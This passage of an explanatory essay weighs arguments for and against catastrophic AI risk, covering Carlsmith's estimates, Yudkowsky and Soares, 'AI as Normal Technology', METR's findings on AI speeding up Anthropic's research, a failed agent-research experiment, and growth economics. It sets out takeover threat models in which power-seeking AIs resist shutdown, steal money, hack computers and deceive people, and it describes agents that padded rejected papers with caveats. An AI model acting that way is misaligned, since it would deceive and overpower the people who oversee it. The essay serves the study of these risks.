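# Does advanced AI pose a distinctive catastrophic risk? The economic and general-intelligence arguments against, and the replies

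## What is in dispute?

The debate over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is about what happens once machines can do most of the thinking people do, and then do it better. *Catastrophic risk* means the chance of human extinction, or of a lasting loss of humanity's ability to decide its own future. A war or a long depression would not count if people could recover and choose their future again.

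*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is AI that can do about the full range of human cognitive work. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The leading AI companies openly aim to build AGI. *The Problem*, a statement by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says human extinction is the expected result of building superintelligence with anything like present methods. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, three of the most cited scientists in the field, signed a one-sentence call to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Many economists and computer scientists think extinction from AI is the wrong thing to worry about.

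If companies could rent a hundred million copies of a system that does a competent engineer's work for a tenth of the wage, the two sides might agree about most of what would happen in the first year, but they disagree about who would be making the decisions in the twentieth. One side draws on economic history and compares the copies to electric motors, which took decades to transform manufacturing because owners had to rebuild their factories around them. Or perhaps the copies resemble a large new workforce, which raises output, pushes down some wages and leaves a political fight over who owns the gains. The other side sees a hundred million newcomers that work faster than people, copy themselves in minutes and have aims that nobody chose with any precision. *Four ways learning econ makes people dumber re future AI* (Byrnes, 2025) describes AGI as "a new intelligent species on Earth" and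 denies that it is labour automation at all.

People who adopt an *economic framing* treat AI's danger as a matter of adoption, growth, trade, wages and ownership. Those who adopt a *general-intelligence framing* judge the danger by what general intelligence is and how far it can go. People on both sides of the dispute use this second framing. Some conclude that machines will leave humans far behind, and others that "far behind" has no clear meaning here.

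### Three claims that sound alike

Sceptics about AI catastrophe make at least three different claims, sometimes several at once. The boldest is a forecast that AI will cause no catastrophe. Anyone confident in this forecast has to think that every way AI could cause one is impossible, or very nearly so.

A more guarded claim is that AI may cause a catastrophe, but one of a familiar kind, such as terrorists using it to design a pathogen or two nuclear powers handing it decisions they should have kept. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) contrasts the passive damage from a plane crash or a reactor meltdown with the threat from a capable agent that seeks power. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread, whereas such an agent would work against the people who want to contain it. People who expect only familiar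 catastrophes are therefore assuming that no such agent will appear, or that it won't gain much power.

Another claim is that the usual argument for catastrophe is badly made. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Grace set out the case in three steps and listed the gaps she saw in it, though she acknowledged that some could probably be filled. In *More Was Possible*, her September 2025 review of a book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Collier counted herself among those who seriously worry about superintelligent AI, but found the book less coherent than the blog posts Yudkowsky wrote almost twenty years earlier. Grace and Collier could both be right even if the risk were one in two, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion.

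### The standard argument as five questions

The standard argument for a distinctive AI catastrophe goes through only if the answer to each of these is yes:

1. Will AIs be able to overpower people?
2. Will they have goals that people would reject?
3. Would taking power serve those goals?
4. Would they succeed against human defences and rival AIs?
5. Would people fail to correct them in time?

Carlsmith is concerned with AI that has three properties, which together fall well short of superintelligence. An AI has *advanced capability* if it outperforms the best humans at some of the tasks that bring real power today, such as science, hacking, strategy or persuasion. It does *agentic planning* if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards objectives. It has *strategic awareness* if that model is accurate enough to predict the effects of getting more computing power, or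 of stopping people who want to switch it off. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game. How far AI advances beyond this level may depend on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI does the research that produces better AI, which then does that research faster. Carlsmith thinks serious risk can arise without it.

In this debate, an AI can have a goal without having feelings. The chess program Stockfish has the goal of winning in the sense that, if one plan is blocked, it finds another way to win. *Misalignment* means that an AI pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would not endorse. This is a worry because engineers do not write an AI's goals directly. They run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the system's behaviour scores well, and more than one set of goals could produce the same good behaviour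 in training. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which selected humans for survival and reproduction but produced a species that invents sucralose, a sweetener with no food value (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). Grace replies that people's values also differ from one another, so an AI's goals need only be close enough to human values, and nobody knows how close that is.

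An AI might have goals that people would reject and still have no reason to seize power. The argument therefore relies on power being useful for most goals. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any long-term goal, so agents with very different goals would have reason to seek them. MIRI adds that shutting an AI down or trying to change its goal would interfere with nearly any goal it might have. The feared result is *takeover*, in which AI systems seize power from people by force, fraud or manipulation. Grace doubts that everything with a goal has this incentive. Someone who cares only about winning the timed chess game in front of her has no use for a long campaign to accumulate resources. Similarly, an AI might run Walmart shrewdly without treating the rest of the universe as a means to Walmart's profits.

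An AI that seeks power would also not necessarily get it. Carlsmith suggests that an AI might use stolen money, hacked computers, hired or deceived humans, automated factories, and copies of itself that coordinate well. It would face monitoring, security teams and other AIs, some of them on people's side, and he expects these defences to be much stronger than they were when he wrote. But AIs could collectively take power from humans without any single AI winning, just as chimpanzees have no say in how the world is run even though no single human rules it.

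*Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape their future. Weak systems are likely to misbehave first, in settings where people can catch them, and Carlsmith calls such episodes warning shots. He is not sure that they would be enough, because developers may train away the misbehavior without fixing its cause, and some will continue because their competitors do. He notes that emissions are still a problem even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, but that accidents led the United States to cut back on nuclear power. Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic because they think engineers get only one try at aligning a superintelligence.

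### From five per cent to ninety-nine

Carlsmith wrote his paper at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and assigned a probability to every step. Each figure in the middle column assumes that all the steps above it have come true. The last column shows the running product of these probabilities.

| Premise: by 2070 ... | Carlsmith's credence | All so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness | 65% | 65% |
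| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
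| That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% on building safe systems covers two of the five questions, whether AIs will have bad goals and whether those goals give them reason to seek power. The two rows on damage and disempowerment combine the questions of whether AIs would succeed and whether the world would correct the problem. A trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human self-government, and Carlsmith thinks it quite possible that the world would correct the problem before it got that far.

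Carlsmith asks readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. With his lowest and highest plausible inputs, the result ranges from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate varies between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. AI could also cause a catastrophe without all six premises being true, so the product is a lower bound. By May 2022 he had raised his estimate above 10%. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, while explaining why he was joining one of the companies that build it.

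The other main statement is the book that Collier reviewed, Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky founded the organisation that became MIRI in 2000, at first with the aim of building superintelligence, and Soares is its president. The book was a *New York Times* bestseller, and its endorsers included the economist and former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, according to 80,000 Hours' *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026). Its thesis, which Kraus quotes in full in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), is that if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence using "anything remotely like current techniques" and anything like today's understanding of AI, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

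The argument follows recognisably the same steps as Carlsmith's. Companies grow AIs rather than design them. Training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, and those goals will be strange. Keeping humans alive is not the most efficient way to achieve them. If humans fought such a system, they would be as outmatched as a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army.

The difference is in the level of confidence. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments intervene aggressively and soon, and Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once put the journalist Kevin Roose's chance of being killed by AI at 99.5%.

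Some of the gap exists because the two sides are estimating different things. The book's claim assumes that superintelligence is built, whereas Carlsmith's 5% allows for a 48% chance that the relevant systems don't become feasible by 2070 or that nobody has strong incentives to build them. Without that allowance, his 2021 figures give about 10%. His estimate also covers systems weaker than superintelligence, and he says more advanced ones would raise it.

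That still leaves a very large difference, much of which comes from how the authors reason. Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of uncertain steps. Yudkowsky and Soares, as AI Frontiers explains, distinguish "hard calls" from "easy calls". It is easy to predict that Stockfish will beat an amateur, even though its individual moves are hard to predict. They think the outcome of building superintelligence is also an easy call, and that uncertainty about each step along the way therefore gives little reason to doubt it.

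Most people who work on AI safety hold views somewhere between these positions. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander describes colleagues who put the chance of catastrophe at 5, 15 or 30 per cent. He puts his own estimate below 25 per cent and guesses that MIRI's real figure is 95 to 99 per cent.

### Who disputes which question

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, much as electricity did. They emphasise *diffusion*, the spread of a technology from invention into everyday use by people and organisations. They see many *bottlenecks* between a capable model and a changed economy, meaning steps that limit the whole process because nobody can speed them up. Slow adoption matters to whether AIs would succeed against human defences and whether people would correct the AIs in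 time, but it has little bearing on what the AIs' goals would be.

Arguments from trade concern whether an AI would have a motive to take power. *Comparative advantage* is the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. If it held between people and AIs, a misaligned AI might do better by trading with people than by fighting them. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who founded the company Mechanize in 2025 to help automate all work, reject the forecast of doom. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who debated Yudkowsky on these matters in 2008, would rely on law and trade to restrain AIs, as they restrain people. He sees much of the fear of alien AI values as a fear of *value drift*, a change over time in what people or their successors care about, which humans have always gone through.

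Sceptical accounts of intelligence bear on whether advanced AI would be able to overpower everyone. If intelligence is a loose bundle of skills, or if humans dominate the planet more through accumulated culture than through brainpower, a machine more intelligent than humans might still be unable to do so. Carlsmith, who is not a sceptic, points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

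Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague at George Mason, is harder to classify, because his main challenge concerns the standard of proof that a prediction of doom must meet. He is optimistic about AI more generally; the Hoover Institution (2026) introduced him in February as unworried about its effects on the workplace.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research, replies to the economists as a group. He thinks their training gives them one set of intuitions about labour and another about capital, and that neither set fits advanced AI, which does the work of labour but is manufactured like capital.

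One route to catastrophe does not require AI to plot a takeover or win a contest for power. In *gradual disempowerment*, people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Alexander compares it to the way kings and nobles faded into the background in the modern era. People only have to keep handing over work and decisions, each time for a sensible reason, until they can no longer take them back.

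## Will AI spread slowly enough for people to stay in control?

People who hand over decisions to AI a few at a time can take them back if they notice trouble early enough. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there will be plenty of time to notice. The AI Futures Project replied that summer with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group also produced *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research and build superintelligence within a few years.

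Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are normal. They see it as a tool that people can and should keep control of, and they reject the picture of it as a separate species, which is how Byrnes describes AGI. Some readers took the title "AI as Normal Technology" to mean that nothing surprising would happen. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world, and say they expect effects on society that nobody can predict from the technology alone.

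### Why they expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate four processes that people tend to confuse. *Invention* is the development of a new AI method, such as the large language model. *Innovation* turns the method into products. *Adoption* is the decision to use one, and *diffusion*, the wider spread of its use, comes last. If a laboratory trains a model that reads X-rays as well as a radiologist does, a software firm still has to build a product a hospital can use, the hospital has to buy it, and the radiologists have to work out who signs the report and who is liable when it is wrong. A laboratory breakthrough may bring the next one closer without shortening these later steps. Each stage has its own speed limits, which is why they expect AI's spread to take decades.

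Narayanan and Kapoor stress safety more than any other limit on how fast AI spreads, and AI Futures begins its criticism with their evidence that safety concerns slow adoption. In earlier work, the two had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what individual people will do, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a parent will mistreat a child. Most of these systems used simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind ChatGPT. Narayanan and Kapoor think a major reason is that the more complex a model is, the harder it is to predict how it will behave outside tests. They cite a tool from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

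Narayanan and Kapoor's other main example is self-driving cars. AlphaZero, a program that learns chess by playing against itself, passed the best humans within hours, because losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better driving gets them onto more roads and driving on more roads supplies better data. But this process took over two decades, because it would have been irresponsible to put mediocre self-driving cars on every road at once to find their mistakes. Some knowledge, such as whether a drug or an economic policy works, also has to come from trying things on people. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let anyone run such experiments as fast as an AI could propose them.

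If AI enters the consequential parts of life this slowly, people can build controls as they go, and the essay predicts that this work will take up a growing part of many jobs. Auditors would test systems before and during use, and a person would step in when monitoring showed a system behaving unexpectedly.

Narayanan and Kapoor put less trust in *alignment*, the effort to give AI the goals its developers intend. Judging whether a user means harm might require giving a model extensive access to that user's personal information, which would break the security rule that a program should have only the access it needs. They compare the problem to phishing, where email filters, browser warnings and staff training do more good than trying to stop people writing fraudulent emails. They accept that alignment has made chatbots less harmful and can slow down a casual wrongdoer, but they want policy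 to centre on *resilience*, which means acting now so that society can cope with developments nobody foresaw. They oppose nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful models in few hands, because they think it concentrates the market and makes society more brittle.

The 2025 guide reduces the argument to the claim that a long chain of events connects a more capable AI to its effects on society. Benefits and risks appear "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed." People can intervene at many points along the chain, so the speed of development matters less than it seems. Narayanan and Kapoor say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many of the limits on its power lie outside the system. A hospital, for example, would still have to permit its use.

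### The boldest adopters

AI Futures thinks that Narayanan and Kapoor have looked at the most cautious adopters, and that the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI spreads. Two days before the group started writing, the social network X had released an update to its chatbot Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler" and produced abuse for hours. X briefly took Grok down, then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

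The group also thinks the essay uses the wrong kind of AI to judge how fast the technology spreads. A hospital has to buy a sepsis predictor, connect it to its records and train the staff, so a careful medical director can delay it for years, but a doctor can use a chatbot with just a phone. One member of the group, a doctor in the San Francisco Bay Area, says he and a growing number of his colleagues regularly type in a treatment plan and ask whether they have missed anything. The group concedes that there are still no good AI tools for predicting sepsis, but thinks AI has spread among doctors without them.

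The two sides rely on these adoption figures, the last of which comes from Narayanan and Kapoor:

| Who | What the figure counts | When |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 76% used ChatGPT in clinical decisions | About 2024 |
| Legal professionals | 79% used AI, up from 19% a year earlier | 2024 |
| Programmers | 62% used AI to help them code, and another 14% planned to | Cited in mid-2025 |
| Microsoft | AI wrote 30% of its code, according to its chief executive | Cited in mid-2025 |
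| Government employees | 51% used AI daily or several times a week | Cited in mid-2025 |
| US adults | 40% used generative AI, for a total of 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours | August 2024 |

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that generative AI reached 40% of American adults in two years, whereas the personal computer took three years to reach 20%. They think this comparison is misleading because computers were expensive and the people who bought them used them for many more hours. AI Futures answers that hours of use are a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. In April 2025, journalists noticed that the formula behind President Trump's new tariffs matched what four popular chatbots suggested when asked for one. The government denied using AI, but if a staffer did use it, a single session would have been enough to produce the formula.

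Nearly every row of the table is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because the figures count people who use AI, and most of those people can ignore its advice. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a treatment plan still makes the decision. But the figures undermine one part of the diffusion argument, the idea that cautious institutions slow down the people inside them. The share of lawyers using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, while many of their firms were presumably still drafting a policy on it.

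AI Futures also argues that self-driving cars took two decades to develop because present AI needs far more examples than a person does, which researchers may fix. Human teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, so the task itself cannot require twenty years of data. Teenagers start with sixteen years' practice at seeing and moving, which weakens the comparison a little, but it still shows that past progress was slow partly because the AI learned inefficiently. AI Futures applies the same argument to social knowledge. ChatGPT already has a few hundred million conversations a day, and a system that learned efficiently could extract a great deal from them. The argument is weaker for drug trials, because if nobody has yet given the drug to a patient, even an efficient system can't find the result in existing data.

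### Does the danger wait for deployment?

In AI Futures' scenario, the adopters that matter most are the AI companies themselves, the government and the military, rather than doctors and lawyers. An AI company doesn't need a regulator's approval to use its newest model on its own code, and its staff are better at using AI than anyone else. The group argues that a company with superintelligence could use it to remove other bottlenecks, for example by persuading bureaucracies to cut red tape. In the summer of 2025, the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, more than a year earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their essay because it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis. AI Futures thanks them for saying so, but replies that an argument against worrying about arms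 races has to cover the military.

The main disagreement is about where the danger arises. Narayanan and Kapoor think it arises as AI spreads through society, at thousands of points where somebody can refuse a system or switch it off, while AI Futures thinks it could arise inside one company before customers have seen the model.

Giving a new model to an AI company's own researchers counts as deployment, because the company has then adopted the model in the essay's sense. The model can start changing the company's code the same afternoon. Risks may still appear only on deployment, but that was reassuring because deployment was expected to be slow and to involve many people, and there is no reason to expect either inside an AI company.

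Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that the important limits lie outside the AI. In their view, power over the environment matters, rather than intelligence itself, and a system that gets better at research still has to get that power from somewhere. AI Futures accepts that monitoring and auditing are valuable while AI is close to human level. In its own scenario, a mediocre control system helps humanity survive long enough to muddle through. For stronger systems, it thinks the phishing analogy fails, and it cites the computer scientist James Mickens, who jokingly divides all security threats into Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and not-Mossad. A good password is enough against ordinary criminals, but nothing you do to your laptop will stop Mossad. Intelligence agencies don't rely on good passwords to protect against their own staff either. They try to make sure that the staff aren't working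 for the enemy, which is the equivalent of aligning an AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also give reasons to doubt that AI research will speed up without limit. The number of AI papers doubles in under two years, but researchers cluster around popular ideas, as they did when they sidelined neural networks for decades. One analysis of citations in 241 subjects found that new ideas have a harder time breaking through in fields that publish more. Developers already rely heavily on AI, so Narayanan and Kapoor predict that automation will increase gradually, with no single moment when self-improvement begins. AI Futures agrees that there will be no such moment, but argues that gradual, continuous progress can still be steep enough to be dangerous.

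In 2025 neither side had much to measure, but by November 2026 there was a good deal of evidence about what AI does inside the companies that make it.

### How fast AI is improving AI

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR's staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI usage, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

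METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Since October 2025, that score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

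Bot Mutiny also reports results that point to a smaller effect. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR includes models from all developers, the figure falls to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because it tunes them less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it calls this estimate very uncertain. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, and it found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

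Outsiders cannot check the strongest part of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions, and it says much of what it saw could be interpreted in more than one way.

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the unredacted version. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much faster the researchers themselves must be going. Capability comes from training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, so the two growth rates add up. If each used to contribute equally and compute keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double (1 + 1 becomes 1 + 3). Cotra allows for a range of two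 to three times. Better algorithms in turn require researchers' labour *L* and compute for experiments *C*. In her simple model the two matter equally, and the rate of discovery *R* is proportional to the square root of their product:

*R* ∝ √(*L* × *C*)

With *C* fixed, doubling *R* takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes more and more labour. Cotra estimates a labour speed-up of very roughly ten times, close to the twelve that Anthropic staff informally report. She compares it to a time warp in which each researcher gets ten days for every day that passes outside.

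Both sides can use this calculation as evidence. Cotra expects better AI to speed up researchers further, who will then build better AI sooner, and says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But if people working ten times as fast have only doubled the pace of progress, bottlenecks of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor describe are already absorbing most of the gain.

The result was still larger than well-informed people had predicted. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and puts the actual figure several months ahead of the *AI 2027* timeline. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk,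 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI has dramatically accelerated progress, defined as twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. On 10 November the company said in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold, because of what it expects from future models rather than what it has observed in current ones.

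When researchers gave OpenAI's agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, compared with 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs. But Udinmwen points out in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that they failed about 75% of the time at writing inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Longer jobs need more supervision. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that people had stepped in at least once during more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

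That same month OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) says the company's people still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures, because research has many other potential bottlenecks.

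The models do much better on tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now complete half of such tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours of skilled human time, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. OpenAI's agents complete slightly under half of real research tasks that take two to four hours. The figures come from different models and tests, but the messiness of everyday research probably explains part of the gap.

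### Two rejected papers

Kapoor and Narayanan have tried to measure the messy part directly. They are on the core team of CRUX, a project that tests AI on long, open-ended work. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports on agents that attempted the research questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about how to detect when the input data for a certain kind of model have drifted from the expected data.

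An agent received the central question without the findings. It could use the open internet, but it could not look up the answer because nobody had published it. It had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented processors for experiments, and was asked to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The original authors then reviewed the result. They had spent months on the same question, so they could judge in detail whether the agent had made progress.

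They rejected both papers, which Claude Opus 4.8 had written. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the paper on personas scored 2 and the one on data drift scored 1. Twelve of the study's co-authors had estimated the chance of at least a weak accept beforehand, and their median estimate was 30%.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing. Nine of the eleven forecasters who answered had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The reviewers found the agents' opening ideas reasonable and similar to their own first attempts.

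The agents struggled when those ideas ran into difficulty. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dismissed them all within fourteen hours based on weak tests, and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The agents could consult an automated reviewer, which never recommended acceptance over about fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

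Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-drift experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own agent software in case their setup had been at fault. That agent also ran experiments that were too small and found nothing new, but it spent the $3,000 in just over two days and left nearly a hundred hours unused.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. The researchers disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. They also could not test what was then Anthropic's strongest model, because the company limits its abilities in frontier AI research. Both companies have since released stronger models. But the failures were clear, and the reviewers objected to the AI's judgement, which a bigger budget would not have fixed.

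METR's result and this one can both be right. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes building a frontier model as a combination of engineering and research. A company could double its pace on well-specified tasks while its agents remained poor at deciding what was worth investigating. Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much frontier progress depends on such decisions. If developers can make most of that progress by improving scores that a computer can check, the rejected papers are weak evidence about how soon research will run without people.

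Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, doubt that this would be enough. They expect faster progress on narrow goals such as efficiency, and they appeal to Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that the slow parts of a process limit the speed of the whole. If AI makes half of all research work a hundred times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job still takes just over half as long as before, so research goes only about twice as fast. If AI speeds up 90% of the work by the same factor, the overall gain is about ninefold, and at 99% it is about fiftyfold.

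Amdahl's law is reassuring, then, only as long as a good part of the work stays slow. Some of the slow work today is people deciding which ideas to pursue and when to give them up. If agents learned to do this well, progress could jump even though the change looked small from outside. A shortage of computing power or the need for data from real-world experiments might still hold it back. Kapoor and Narayanan mention both, along with bottlenecks that nobody has recognised yet because they aren't what limits progress now.

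### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stood in November 2026

Their position has moved since the original essay. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, STABL, and say they take recursive self-improvement seriously. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that the pace of society's transformation will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They regard alignment as one defence among many, and resilience as the most neglected.

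STABL's founders chart opinion about AI on two axes: how seriously people take its potential, and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many AI chief executives share a corner with some of the industry's strongest critics, because both groups assume that superintelligence would remove every bottleneck. People who treat existing professions and rules as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, are in the opposite corner. The founders want to take both the technology and the bottlenecks seriously. If clinical trials hold up new medicines, they say, the next question is how to make trials faster.

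Asking how to speed up trials and regulation is sensible in medicine, but it weakens the case for expecting slow change, because slow trials and cautious regulators were part of what was supposed to give people time. The more reformers succeed, the less anyone can count on delay, and the more depends on whether the reformed institutions can keep control at the higher speed.

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. AI Futures calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", and both groups favour transparency requirements, whistleblower protections, incident reporting and international cooperation. They still differ on what to do when building resilience conflicts with preventing a takeover, as it may over freely available models. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available and plan their defences around that. AI Futures is more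 concerned about the AI companies, which it expects to reach a dangerous level of capability well before any open model does.

Resilience also requires that people outside the companies learn what is happening in time to act. Kapoor and colleagues want to test claims about self-improvement partly to get early warning of its effects, and they plan to repeat the CRUX experiments regularly with newer models. But those experiments use models that outsiders can obtain, while the acceleration at Anthropic showed up most clearly in internal models that the public had not seen. Most of the evidence that METR found most informative about this acceleration is still confidential.

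## Does economic growth measure how dangerous AI is?

Many economists judge AI by its likely effect on economic growth, usually measured by *gross domestic product* (GDP), the market value of everything a country produces in a year. Using GDP in this way assumes that a technology powerful enough to overthrow humanity would first make it very rich. On that assumption, extinction seems far-fetched if AI adds only half a percentage point a year to growth.

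### Counting tasks

Economists often estimate AI's effect on growth by multiplying the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average saving on each one. If AI takes over tasks that account for 5% of all costs and does them 20% more cheaply, the economy can produce the same output for 1% less.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, made the best-known estimate of this kind in 2024. He started from research suggesting that AI could do or help with about 20% of work tasks in the United States. He assumed that companies would find AI profitable for about 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With an average cost saving of a little over 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by about 0.66% over the decade. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite this result as less than 0.1 percentage points a year, and note that Philippe Aghion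 and Simon Bunel, who questioned some of Acemoglu's inputs, arrived at 0.7 points a year.

The multiplication is simple, so people disagree almost entirely about the inputs, which depend on how good AI will be. Byrnes objects that Acemoglu's estimate assumes no new technique will go far beyond today's language models within ten years, even though these models didn't exist ten years earlier. He accepts that the assumption might be right, but thinks the paper should have stated it in its first sentence. Acemoglu's inputs come from the first year or so after ChatGPT's release, and the share of tasks that AI can do has changed a lot since then.

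### What infinite software is worth

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, growth economists at Stanford, argue that growth could be slow even if AI is very capable. They ask what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at some tasks and no better at the rest. The answer depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When it is below one, every task is essential, just as a restaurant with unlimited cooks and one waiter can serve only as many tables as the waiter can handle.

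Suppose that output *Y* needs two kinds of task, *A* and *B*, in equal weight, and that the elasticity is one half. The standard formula for production then becomes

1/*Y* = ½ × 1/*A* + ½ × 1/*B*

If *A* and *B* both start at 1, so does *Y*. With *B* still at 1, making *A* ten times as large raises *Y* to 1.82, and making it a hundred times as large raises *Y* to 1.98. As *A* goes to infinity, 1/*A* approaches zero and 1/*Y* approaches ½, so even unlimited productivity at half of the work would only double output.

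Jones and Tonetti derive a general version. If the automated tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and the elasticity is σ, infinite productivity at those tasks multiplies GDP by

(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

The first two rows of this table give their examples, and the last row applies the formula to half of the economy.

| Work that AI does with infinite productivity | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = ¼ | Gain if σ = ½ | Gain if σ = ¾ |
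|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.7% | 2% | 6% |
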